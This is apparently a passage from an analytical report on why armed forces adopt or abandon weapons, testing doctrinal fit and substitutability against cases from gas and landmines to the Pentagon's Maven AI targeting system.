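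Watts defines long-range strike by how forces find the target, not by distance. Such strikes require a network that can locate a target and direct a weapon to it almost immediately. Few other countries had needed to do this far from home, and those with the technical ability had not been willing to pay for it. The networks were also extremely difficult to keep working in combat. The low need for these networks fits the two-factor hypothesis, but their cost and the difficulty of integration are matters of adoption capacity.

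Simpler precision weapons spread much further. Guided weapons rose from 18 percent of the British air force's munitions in 1991 to as much as 85 percent in 2003, according to Defense Update's *Precision Strike Weapons*. By 2013 at least ten countries were making short-range guided weapons, including China, Russia, India and Iran. Watts predicted that these weapons would spread widely and rapidly over the next decade, even to countries that could not make them.

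### What Ukraine has added

The war in Ukraine has largely confirmed that prediction, although cheap drones have mattered more than the guided shells and rockets Watts emphasized. *Beast in the Machine* (Dougherty, 2026) describes Ukrainian operators dropping small grenades through the open hatches of Russian armored vehicles. Ukraine has also used small drones to destroy Russian bombers on the ground. In 2006, students working on an American naval project had already built a radio-controlled plane that could attack parked aircraft, for under $300 excluding explosives. Almost two decades passed before Ukraine carried out such attacks on a large scale.

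Satellite guidance works through clouds, but it depends on weak radio signals that can be jammed. Russian jamming has made some of Ukraine's satellite-guided weapons, including the American Excalibur artillery shell, much less accurate. Jamming can also disable radio-controlled drones.

Watts's artillery figures show how much jamming can matter. At 30 kilometers, half of ordinary 155-millimeter shells land within 260 meters of the target, and each shell is lethal within about 50 meters. A satellite guidance kit with a target price below $3,000 reduces the 260 meters to about 30. If misses follow a bell curve, a gun crew would need about 90 ordinary shells for a 90 percent chance of landing one within 50 meters of the target, but only two guided ones. If jamming makes the kit useless, the crew needs about 90 shells again.

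Both armies have relied heavily on massed artillery, at times firing thousands of unguided shells a day. This is partly because of jamming, but also because guided shells are scarce and a barrage meant to keep enemy soldiers under cover does not have to be precise. Excalibur has also been expensive, at about $223,000 a shell including development, and in 2010 the US Army cut its planned purchase from 30,388 to 7,508.

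Shortages of guided weapons are not new either. By the ninth week of the war in Afghanistan in 2001, American forces had used about half of their roughly 10,000 JDAM kits. The United States raised monthly production from 750 kits to 5,000 over the next two years. But Ukraine has had to depend on foreign factories for many of its guided weapons, so ordinary shells and locally made drones have been more valuable to it than their accuracy alone would suggest.

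Dougherty expects "one shot, one kill" to become the standard for almost every kind of weapon. The spread of cheap drones supports that forecast, but the continued use of massed artillery suggests that precise and imprecise weapons will coexist for some time.

### Predicting direction and speed

An analyst in 1972 could have used the two factors to predict that guided bombs would replace unguided ones against bridges and bunkers, but predicting when would have been much harder. A forecast that most American bombs would be guided would have been wrong for 1985 but right for 2005.

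Substitutability may still help with timing if the analyst considers each kind of target separately. Watts compares several parts of the American armed forces, which all had access to the same country's money and technology:

- **Submarine crews** began turning to guided torpedoes before the Second World War had ended. An enemy submarine could turn, dive and stay underwater, and an unguided torpedo had little chance of hitting it.
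- **Fighter crews** kept their guided Sparrow missile after it performed dismally over Vietnam, and improved electronics eventually made it reliable. They needed to hit fast aircraft at long range, in any weather.
- **Bomber and attack crews** had a tolerable alternative for many fixed targets, and waited about two decades.
- **Tank crews** still relied mainly on guns in 2007. A tank gun was accurate at 3,000 to 4,000 meters, and its shell arrived before the target could move out of the way.

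The order suggests that forces take longer to adopt a new weapon when the existing alternative is better. This is some of the best evidence for substitutability as a predictor, because differences between countries cannot explain it. But Watts worked out the pattern after the outcomes were known, and he also thinks culture lengthened the delay where the need was less urgent.

A forecaster can therefore do better by identifying what would make the existing alternative fail than by guessing a single date. For the F-16, that condition was an enemy whose air defenses forced pilots to bomb from high altitude. Anyone who knew the aircraft's aiming error could have calculated the resulting loss of accuracy before the Gulf War.

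## How well the two factors predict, compared with rival explanations

Doctrinal fit and substitutability help a forecaster only if they point the right way before anyone knows the outcome. The table below applies them to eleven decisions about chemical, biological and tactical nuclear weapons and precision munitions. Every row follows the same rules:

- **Date:** Plans, forces and enemies count as they stood in the year given. For weapons used in a war, that year is no later than the start of the war.
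- **Fit** is good if the force already planned to do the job in question and could use the capability without changing how it fought.
- **A substitute** exists if something the force already had could do the job well enough against the enemy it expected.
- **Prediction:** Good fit and no substitute mean adoption. Poor fit and a substitute mean neglect or abandonment. Any other combination gives no prediction.
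- **Result:** The test is assimilation, meaning that ordinary units expected to use the capability within ten years.

| Decision | Fit | Substitute | Prediction | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, British and German armies, 1939 | Poor | Yes | Neglect | Stockpiled, hardly used | Right |
| Gas, Iraq, 1980 | Poor | Yes | Neglect | Used heavily against Iran | Wrong |
| Tear gas, Russia, 2021 | Poor | Yes | Neglect | Standard practice in Ukraine | Wrong |
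| Biological weapons, United States, 1969 | Poor | Yes | Abandon | Abandoned | Right |
| Biological weapons, Soviet Union, 1970 | Poor | Yes | Neglect | Huge program, role in war plans unknown | Undecided |
| Tactical nuclear weapons, US Army, 1953 | Poor | No | None | Adopted | None |
| Tactical nuclear weapons, United States, 1991 | Poor | Yes | Abandon | Mostly withdrawn | Right |
| Tactical nuclear weapons, Russia, 1991 | Good | No | Keep | Kept in smaller numbers | Right |
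| Laser-guided bombs, US Air Force, 1972 | Good | No | Adopt | Most bombs still unguided | Wrong |
| Missiles with guided anti-tank submunitions, US Army, 1982 | Good | No | Adopt | Few bought | Wrong |
| Reconnaissance-strike complex, Soviet Union, 1984 | Good | No | Adopt | Never completed | Wrong |

The two factors gave a clear prediction in ten cases, and the result is public in nine of those. Four predictions were right and five were wrong. A forecaster who always predicted that the force would not come to rely on the weapon would have been right six times.

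More generous rules would improve the score. If an analyst had rated Iraq and Russia after their offensives stalled, both predictions would have been right. Dropping the ten-year deadline as well would make the prediction for laser-guided bombs right, for a total of seven out of nine. Counting stockpiling as adoption would lower the score, because the predictions about gas in 1939 and Soviet biological weapons would then be wrong.

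These codings are judgments about a few famous cases, and anyone who codes them already knows how they ended. The table leaves out blinding lasers because there is evidence on what could replace them but not on how well they suited any army's plans.

Predictions that a force would adopt or keep a weapon were wrong more often (three of four) than predictions that it would neglect or abandon one (two of five). Forces that wanted a capability and had no alternative to it often did not get it, at least not within ten years.

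### Adoption capacity

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on two requirements and on how well each state can meet them. The first is financial intensity, or how much money the innovation requires. The second is organizational capital, a force's ability to change how it recruits, trains and fights.

Aircraft carriers require a lot of both. After the Second World War, carrier technology spread much further than carrier warfare, the practice of fighting with carriers and their aircraft as a fleet. Most navies decided the cost was too high. Some relied on the United States instead, and many bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten carriers.

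Nuclear weapons require a lot of money but little reorganization, because even a crude bomb gives its owner enormous power. A state can pay for them gradually, which it cannot do with a battleship. The cost has fallen as knowledge has spread and more scientists have gained experience, so poorer states have been able to build them. Many states that could have built a bomb chose American protection instead and accepted the obligations of an alliance.

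Suicide bombing costs little money but is hard on an organization, because it kills the group's own members and their expertise is lost with them. Horowitz uses this to explain why older groups with established methods, such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, never adopted it, while al-Qaeda did.

#### Criticism of the measures

The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli challenged the statistics behind the suicide bombing case. Horowitz had studied 233 terrorist groups, used a group's age to measure its rigidity, and found that older groups were less likely to adopt suicide attacks. Gilli and Gilli (2015) point out in *Authors’ Response* that Horowitz calculated age by subtracting the founding year from 2006. A group founded in 1983 that lasted one year therefore counted as 23 years old.

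Of the 41 groups in the data that used suicide attacks, 18 formed after September 11, 2001. Those groups may have formed because their founders already wanted to use such attacks, in which case their youth doesn't explain why they used them. Gilli and Gilli also argue that a group's size would measure its rigidity better than its age does.

Horowitz replied that the theory's main prediction concerned whether a group formed before or after 1981, the year Horowitz treated as the tactic's debut. Gilli and Gilli answered that a group's founding date measures its surroundings more than its flexibility, since later groups had more examples to copy.

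Gilli and Gilli's most important objection is that Horowitz assumed every group had the same interest in suicide attacks. On that assumption, any group that did not adopt them must have been unable to. Gilli and Gilli added a measure of incentive, the number of armored vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army, reasoning that groups facing better-protected enemies have more use for suicide attacks. With this measure included, Horowitz's key variable was no longer statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level in seven of their nine models. Horowitz objected that suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as police stations, where tanks matter little, and Gilli and Gilli concede that their measure is imperfect. They also accept that organizational problems slow the spread of other innovations, including drones.

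#### Where it differs from the two factors

Fit and substitutability concern whether a force has reason to want a capability, while adoption capacity concerns whether the force can adopt it. The theories therefore disagree when a force wants a capability it cannot adopt, or could adopt one it has little reason to want. The Soviet reconnaissance-strike complex supports Horowitz, because Soviet officers wanted it but their country could not build it. The American decision to give up biological weapons supports the two factors, because the United States had the money and organization to keep them.

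Adoption capacity does not explain every failed prediction of adoption. The US Army had more money than any rival but still bought few of its anti-tank missiles. Adoption capacity explains the delay in guided bombs only if pilots' attachment to their aircraft counts as a shortage of organizational capital, and an analyst could equally describe that attachment as a poor fit with the service's identity.

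The carrier and nuclear cases do not separate the theories well either. A navy that cannot afford carriers and buys submarines to sink them fits both theories, because submarines are also a cheaper way to do part of a carrier's job. Similarly, an ally's nuclear protection is a substitute for a national bomb. Germany and Japan are more informative because both had the wealth and technical ability to build nuclear weapons, but they had American protection and did not build them. That favors substitutability, although both also made legal commitments not to build such weapons.

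### Military value, horribleness and feasibility

Scharre and Lamberth try to explain when states succeed in restraining a weapon by limiting its development, numbers, deployment or use. In their model, success depends on how desirable and how feasible restraint is.

To judge desirability, states weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness. A weapon can seem horrible because it wounds cruelly, kills civilians indiscriminately, or threatens political or military stability. Value usually matters most. Feasibility depends on four conditions:

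- States agree clearly on what the limit forbids.
- Armed forces can obey it in practice.
- Each side can tell whether the other is obeying.
- Few enough states have to take part.

Earlier bans also make later ones easier. Scharre and Lamberth think the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines probably made the 2008 ban on cluster munitions possible. This can produce odd results. Police forces use expanding bullets, which are less likely to pass through one person and hit another, but many states forbid their soldiers to use them because of a declaration signed in 1899.

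Scharre and Lamberth's model overlaps with substitutability, since it counts unique access or a unique capability as part of military value. It does not treat doctrinal fit as a separate factor. The biggest difference is that it includes horribleness, which the two-factor hypothesis leaves out. If two weapons fit a force's doctrine equally well and have equally good substitutes, the two factors predict the same treatment for both, however much the public hates one of them.

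Scharre and Lamberth's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* also gives reciprocity a central role. A force holds back because it expects the enemy to hold back too. The paper cites James Morrow's study of violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and concluded that "Unilateral restraint is rare."

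Reciprocity predicts the table's three chemical cases better than the two factors do. Britain and Germany could each have retaliated with gas, and neither used it against the other. Iran in the early 1980s and Ukraine after 2022 had little or nothing to retaliate with, and Iraq and Russia used chemicals against them. But reciprocity does not explain wars in which a state could have used gas safely and did not, such as the American war in Korea.

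The two factors predict the American decisions of 1969 and 1991 better than reciprocity does. Nixon gave up biological weapons before any treaty required it, and Bush withdrew tactical nuclear weapons without waiting for Moscow to agree. A forecaster relying on reciprocity would have expected long negotiations. These decisions do not contradict Morrow's finding, however, because it concerns conduct during wars.

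### Submarines and the bombing of cities

Much of the evidence for doctrinal fit comes from submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities, so these cases are only a partly independent test. The two factors correctly predict whether each of the four forces escalated or held back in the first year of the Second World War. German submarines and British bombers escalated, while British submarines and German bombers at first held back.

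The prediction for the German air force soon failed. After the British bombed Berlin, Hitler began the Blitz, a long bombing campaign against London. German doctrine had not changed much by then, but the German army could not cross the Channel to finish the war, so victories on land could no longer substitute for bombing. Lamberth and Scharre attribute the change to reciprocity. They believe Hitler had spared British cities for fear of retaliation, though Legro's evidence counts against that explanation.

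Feasibility explains why legal limits on submarine warfare were hard to obey, which neither fit nor substitutability does. Maritime law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant crew aboard before sinking the ship. Germany tried to obey early in the First World War, but surfacing removed a submarine's only protection and left it vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. The 1907 ban on bombing "undefended" cities had a similar flaw, because its drafters did not foresee how poorly any city could defend itself from the air.

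A forecaster who had asked only whether Germany wanted to attack trade would have expected the submarine rules to fail from the start. Feasibility predicts the outcome more closely. Germany made an honest attempt at restraint, which broke down once crews learned how it disadvantaged them.

### Landmines and cluster munitions

The 1997 Ottawa Treaty bans anti-personnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on or disturbs them. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer them. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, which totaled more than 55 million mines. In 2022 Scharre and Lamberth judged the bans on landmines and cluster munitions largely successful, and attributed this partly to the bans being total and therefore clear.

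Five European members have since left the Mine Ban Treaty. Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia gave notice on June 27, 2025, Finland on July 10 and Poland on August 20, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). Each exit took effect six months later, and 162 members remain. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

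Ukraine could not leave in the same way, since a withdrawal does not take effect while a state is at war. In July 2025 it announced it was suspending the treaty, but the other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension.

The United States never joined the treaty, arguing that it needed mines in Korea. For two decades it still behaved almost like a member, using the banned mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and making no new ones. It then sent some to Ukraine in 2024, and a memorandum by Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth in December 2025 removed the geographic limits on American use. Treaty membership is therefore a poor measure of adoption, because the United States long used mines less than it legally could, and a current member now wants to be free of its obligations.

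#### The reasons governments gave

The official reasons concern Russia. The Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (March 2025) says that military threats had "significantly increased" and that the four countries' forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". It does not name a task that other weapons had failed to perform.

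Lithuania had given similar reasons for leaving the Convention on Cluster Munitions earlier that month. Militarnyi's *Lithuania Withdraws from Cluster Munitions Ban, Citing Security Concerns* reports that Lithuanian officials also pointed to Russia's use of these weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions states should uphold ban treaty* (2025) counts at least 47 countries that condemned the decision. More than 110 states remain bound by the convention.

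Finland explained its decision in much more detail. Its case is the best available test of the two factors because it gave up mines, paid for substitutes, and then changed its mind.

#### Finland's substitutes

A Finnish working group concluded in 2003 and 2004 that mines suited the country's terrain and its conscript army, because soldiers with little training can learn to lay them. Mines also protected other obstacles by making them dangerous to clear. The armed forces did not recommend giving up mines. Mines fit Finnish doctrine well and no single weapon could fully replace them, so the two factors would have predicted that Finland would keep them.

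Finland instead joined the treaty in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines by 2015. The government wanted to reconcile national defense with its standing as a supporter of arms control and humanitarian law. The two factors again predict the wrong outcome. Scharre and Lamberth's model fits this case better because it gives weight to a weapon's reputation.

To replace the mines, Finland spent about €200 million on anti-tank mines, charges that hinder mine clearing, directional explosive charges, small drones and night-vision equipment. It spent roughly another €100 million on heavy rocket launchers. Scharre and Lamberth observe that the treaty's drafters kept the ban itself simple and put complicated exceptions into the definition of a mine. Anti-tank mines and charges that a soldier sets off by remote control therefore remained legal, and Finland bought both.

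The ammunition available for the rocket launchers includes cargo rounds, which carry smaller munitions to the target. A substitute for one widely banned weapon can therefore closely resemble another, in this case cluster munitions. Finland had never joined the treaty banning them.

Finnish governments have disagreed about how well other weapons replaced anti-personnel mines. In 2019 a minister told parliament that the lost capability had in practice been replaced (Finnish Parliament, *Vastaus kirjalliseen kysymykseen KK 102/2019 vp*, 2019). The Finnish government later argued in *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle jalkaväkimiinojen käytön, varastoinnin, tuotannon ja siirron kieltämisestä* (2025), its bill to leave the treaty banning the mines, that full replacement had never been possible, even though the purchases had gone to plan. It wrote that no alternative matched mines in working without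 someone to fire them, closing off ground for long periods and frightening soldiers.

The equipment was largely the same in both years, but in 2019 the minister was defending the decision to join, and in 2025 the government was defending the decision to leave. Official statements about substitutes may therefore be unreliable evidence, since a government's rating of them can follow from its policy.

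#### Failing substitutes or a rising threat

The strongest evidence that substitutes for mines had failed comes from Ukraine. The Finnish Parliament's Defence Committee, in *Valiokunnan lausunto PuVL 4/2025 vp* (2025), noted that modern explosives with sensors cost more, need constant maintenance and are vulnerable to jamming. Simple mines still work when radios fail. The committee also cited the failure of Ukraine's counteroffensive in summer 2023, when Russian minefields and fortifications proved very hard to break through.

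SaferGlobe (2025), a Finnish research group on peace and security, disagreed. It argued that mines might add only a little because Finland was already among the best in the world at building obstacles. It also argued that if Russia occupied and mined Finnish land, Finland would need help with clearance from countries still in the treaty.

The threat changed more than any of the substitutes for mines did. In 2012 the government called the threat of large-scale military force small, though not impossible. By 2024 it wanted to be able to fight a large-scale war for years. The working group had already noted in 2003 that mines would matter less if Finland stopped planning for a large-scale attack. The committee called Russia's aggression the only reason for leaving the Ottawa Convention.

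A rising threat can reverse a decision even if the substitutes stay as good as before. In an invented example, stopping an invasion is worth 100 points when an invasion is a serious danger and 25 when it seems remote. Mines would achieve 60 percent of the task and the substitutes 50 percent, and bringing mines back means a loss of 8 points in money and diplomatic trouble. The mines' 10-percentage-point advantage is worth 10 points when the danger is serious, enough to justify bringing them back, but only 2.5 points when it seems remote.

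| Invented points | Remote threat | Serious threat |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of mines | 15 | 60 |
| Benefit of substitutes | 12.5 | 50 |
| Cost of bringing mines back | 8 | 8 |
| **Value over replacement** | **−5.5** | **2** |

Rating fit as good or poor and substitutes as present or absent doesn't measure how badly a force needs the job done. Finland's substitutes for mines were probably always somewhat worse than mines, but the difference seemed tolerable while invasion was unlikely. After 2022 it no longer did. Both explanations are therefore partly right, but the threat explains most of Finland's change of policy. The other four countries' public reasons are almost entirely about the threat.

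The threat does not explain everything, since Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty. Public disapproval persists, and the case for the ban has not weakened. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). At least 84 percent were civilians, according to Global Rift. In Scharre and Lamberth's terms, the weapon remained as horrible as ever while its perceived value rose. Their model also accounts for the role of Russia, which never joined the treaty and so gave its neighbors no restraint to reciprocate.

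Adoption capacity theory doesn't explain why so many states gave up mines or why five changed their minds, because mines are cheap and easy to use, so almost any army could have them.

A state can also leave a treaty without adopting the weapon it banned. Finland's exit allowed it "to start planning for reintroducing anti-personnel mines", according to the Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to manufacture mines again. Because mines fit Finnish doctrine well, the threat is serious and the substitutes are imperfect, the two factors predict that ordinary Finnish units will train with mines by 2036. The prediction will have failed if Finland remains legally free to use mines but those units are not training with them by then.

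### Weapons that nobody built

Every weapon in the first table reached at least serious development, and most entered service. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that the record is biased against technologies that states abandoned early. People remember frightening new weapons and failed treaties, but proposals that never got past the design stage are barely documented, if at all.

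Maas collects many examples of abandoned military technologies. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons meant to spread "death dust". The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built. Of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states started or considered, most ended without a bomb. Because these are only the publicly documented cases, Maas thinks the total may be much higher.

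Hindsight adds to the bias because, once a state has dropped a technology over its risks or cost, later observers tend to assume that it would never have worked and that the state would have raced to build it if it had. Observers can make the same mistake when they judge how well a technology fit a state's doctrine.

Including the missing abandoned projects could strengthen or weaken the evidence for the two-factor hypothesis. The evidence would be much stronger if most of these projects fit no force's plans and duplicated existing weapons. It would be weaker if many suited a force well and had no substitute, but were abandoned because of a treaty or a feud between ministries. Maas gives examples of such obstacles, including bureaucratic infighting that delayed India's nuclear weapons program.

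The opposite mistake is to see restraint where officials made an ordinary military or economic judgment. Maas acknowledges that some states dropped technologies because they seemed unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and a redundant technology is a highly substitutable one. A country with thousands of hydrogen bombs had little use for Teller's giant one, so leaving it unbuilt took little restraint. Many of the abandoned nuclear programs may also be poor evidence of restraint, since Horowitz explains much of the same behavior by cost and American protection.

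One of Maas's civilian examples shows how hard it can be to separate culture from performance. Electric cars competed with gasoline cars in the United States around 1900, and Maas attributes their decline to buyers who saw gasoline cars as more masculine and better for touring. But touring requires range, and the batteries of the time stored little energy, so this preference may partly have been a judgment about performance. A difference in performance may also partly result from buyers' tastes, because those tastes affect which technology attracts the money to improve.

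Maas still has good evidence against the view that states build whatever works. Concerns about risk and treaty commitments helped stop several exotic American nuclear delivery systems, and treaties ended the weather-control programs of the Vietnam era. A forecaster using only doctrinal fit and substitutability could not have predicted which of these projects would conflict with a treaty.

A fairer sample would start from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as every project in one year's weapons research budget. Analysts could rate each project on the two factors, using documents from the time, and check what had entered service ten years later. Since most such projects never become lasting capabilities, predictions based on the two factors would have to be more accurate than a forecast that every project would fail.

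## AI for analysis, targeting and planning

Decision-support software leaves the final choice to a person, so an armed force can adopt it without deciding how far to trust a machine with a weapon. The best-documented example is Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. By September 2026 Maven had become a general command system with more than 100,000 users, and American forces had used it to choose targets in a war with Iran.

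Doctrine and substitutability would probably have predicted that American forces would adopt Maven, but not what it became. There is much less public evidence that Maven improves military results than that people use it.

### From drone video to a command system

*Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) describes intelligence analysts in 2017 spending 16-hour days searching drone video for small signs of a threat. Stanley once led Project Maven and is now the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Drones recorded so much during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan that nobody ever watched some of the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS. Google helped build Maven's first image-recognition models but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place.

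In 2022 the Pentagon began dividing Maven between the agency that analyzes satellite imagery and a new office for data and AI. The transfer to the new office stalled that autumn because Congress had not passed a full budget and the stopgap law in force did not fund such moves (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). Neither doctrinal fit nor substitutability explains this delay. It is closer to a problem of adoption capacity, though the Pentagon had plenty of money overall.

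Maven was soon growing again. In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, the software that most users now see, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, with its own stable funding, by the end of September. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) quotes Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, who thought the schedule aggressive but said Maven was growing "because people like it".

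The U.S. Army has also begun teaching Maven at its staff college, according to its *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*. Vincent's *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps told its commands to provide accounts to authorized personnel at every level from October 2026. But in August, people familiar with the program said the Pentagon had disclosed little evidence of progress beyond fragmented deployments, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). Maven has clearly reached the large headquarters, but it is less clear whether ordinary units expect to fight with it.

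### From sensor to target list

Public demonstrations and press reports describe roughly this sequence:

1. Maven takes in drone video, satellite images, radar data, intercepted communications and documents. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources.
2. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target.
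3. An analyst checks the label and, with a few clicks, moves the detection into a shared list of tasks.
4. A user asks for targets of a certain kind, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and the software ranks them by importance.
5. For a chosen target, the software suggests aircraft or other weapons and compares their distance, fuel needs and time to strike.
6. An officer selects an option and orders the attack.
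7. The software reviews damage reports and produces a new list, all within minutes.

According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), ranking targets by type became possible after Palantir added Anthropic's language model, Claude, in late 2024. Language models also let analysts ask questions in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS said that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had added a fivefold gain, but no public measurement supports either figure.

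### Coding the decision of 2017

The rules used for the eleven earlier decisions also work for Maven. It fit American doctrine well in 2017 because American forces already planned to win by finding targets and hitting them quickly with precision munitions. Maven was meant to speed up a job that headquarters already did. The available substitute was more analysts, and the Pentagon could not have hired enough. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one person would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

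AI for analysis, targeting and planning fits doctrine well and has no adequate substitute, so the two factors predict adoption within ten years, by 2027. That prediction looks right if Maven continues to spread into training and lower-level units. It would raise the factors' score from four correct predictions out of nine to five out of ten, though this rating was also made with hindsight.

A skeptic could also say that a large staff with older software might have been a good enough substitute against the insurgents the United States was fighting in 2017. Many regard the targeting staff of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq as the most efficient in American history. If the substitute was rated good enough, the two factors would have given no prediction.

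The product has also changed since 2017, when a forecast would have concerned image recognition. Stanley writes that the idea behind those early models was "correct but insufficient", because analysts still had to turn between eight disconnected screens and assemble their findings in PowerPoint. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Maven, said that before such tools his people spent 97 percent of their time getting data together. Much of what officers like about Maven may therefore be ordinary data integration. Anyone who credits all of its success to AI will overestimate how readily forces will adopt AI without that integration.

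### What Maven replaces and what it complements

Stanley says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). It also saves staff time. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 targeting staff, which was a hundred times larger. This comparison overstates the software's effect, because the corps faced no enemy trying to deceive it and also benefited from twenty years of improvements in sensors and networks.

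Munitions are the most important complement. American forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, or about 340 a day. A force that has run out of munitions gains little from a longer target list, so Maven should be most valuable to forces with large stocks of precision munitions and the aircraft to deliver them.

Faster targeting also shifts the shortage to munitions and supplies. Stanley said the war had exposed a need to see the munitions inventory more clearly (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Two weeks later he wondered aloud whether American supply chains could support such a campaign for months or years. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes him as saying that the Pentagon was very good at tactical uses of AI but "not good" at understanding its supply data.

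Maven is both a substitute for analysts and a complement to them. Armed forces that use it need fewer analysts to watch video, but each remaining analyst's check matters more because a mistaken label can now reach a strike order within minutes.

### Lindsay's argument about data and judgment

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article the military technology scholar Jon Lindsay wrote soon after ChatGPT appeared, gives a reason to expect AI to spread unevenly within a force. It divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Machine learning automates prediction, in the broad sense of filling in missing information. A weather model can estimate the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella also depends on how much a person minds getting wet. Weighing that takes judgment, which includes deciding what matters and which trade-offs are worth making.

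As AI makes prediction easier, data and judgment become more valuable because prediction is useless without them. Businesses can often supply both because they have records of years of similar transactions, laws that make other people's behavior fairly regular, and an agreed goal such as profit. Armed forces at war have fewer of these advantages. The enemy hides and lies, each war differs from the last, and allies, services and politicians disagree about what they want. Lindsay concludes that AI will work best where institutions have already standardized their data and agreed on their goals, and names logistics, administration, medicine and intelligence analysis among the most promising fields.

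Lindsay takes eight conditions that favor automation from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. The ratings below are rough judgments of how well two military tasks meet them.

| Condition that favors automation | Summarizing a day's cargo flights | Choosing what to attack in a campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Clear inputs and outputs | Yes | No |
| Many past examples in digital form | Yes | Few |
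| Clear goals and feedback | Yes | Disputed |
| Little need for background knowledge | Mostly | No |
| Little need to explain the answer | Mostly | No |
| Tolerance for error | Fairly high | Low for many targets |
| A task that changes slowly | Mostly | No |
| No physical skill required | Yes | Yes |

#### Logistics and office work

US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and cargo around the world, is a good test of the left-hand column. During the Iran war it seated data scientists beside its operations staff and asked them for a working version of each tool within 24 hours. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they built about 33 apps in two weeks. One app picked out State Department cables that might affect flights or bases. Another summarized the previous day's movements in about 15 seconds, a job that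 had kept four or five people busy for hours.

These results fit Lindsay's argument, including the prediction that AI would increase the need for skilled people nearby to adapt it. But they come from the command's own chief data and AI officer, and only some of the prototypes are still in use.

Office work looks similar. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial language models, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes uses such as filling in travel forms and handling planning, policy and logistics documents. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said a report to Congress that would have taken 200 staff hours now takes five. Such reports have a standard form and many earlier examples, and mistakes in them rarely cause deaths.

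#### Targeting and command

Lindsay's ranking of tasks has held up less well. The Pentagon used Maven heavily for targeting before it had organized its supply data, although supply is supposed to be the easier field. Lindsay's underlying mechanism can explain this. Targeting data came largely from the military's own sensors and passed through procedures that staffs had rehearsed for decades, whereas supply data originate with private companies. A forecaster should therefore look at the state of the data for each task rather than assume that armed forces will adopt AI for dull work first.

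Language models have also weakened one of the eight conditions. They have broad background knowledge, and Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, says they can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible plans. This is closer to command work than Lindsay expected AI to get. According to the public accounts, people still set a campaign's aims and decide which risks to civilians are acceptable.

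In the deadliest known error of the Iran war, American missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab on February 28, 2026. The school had once been part of a military base. Estimates of the number killed range from about 150 to 175, and most of the dead were children. Klare reports Central Command's preliminary finding that intelligence maps did not show the site had long been in civilian use. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

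Later reporting attributed a larger role to AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's finding that an unreleased Pentagon review blamed outdated intelligence and satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) noted that the inquiry was still unpublished and AI's exact role unresolved.

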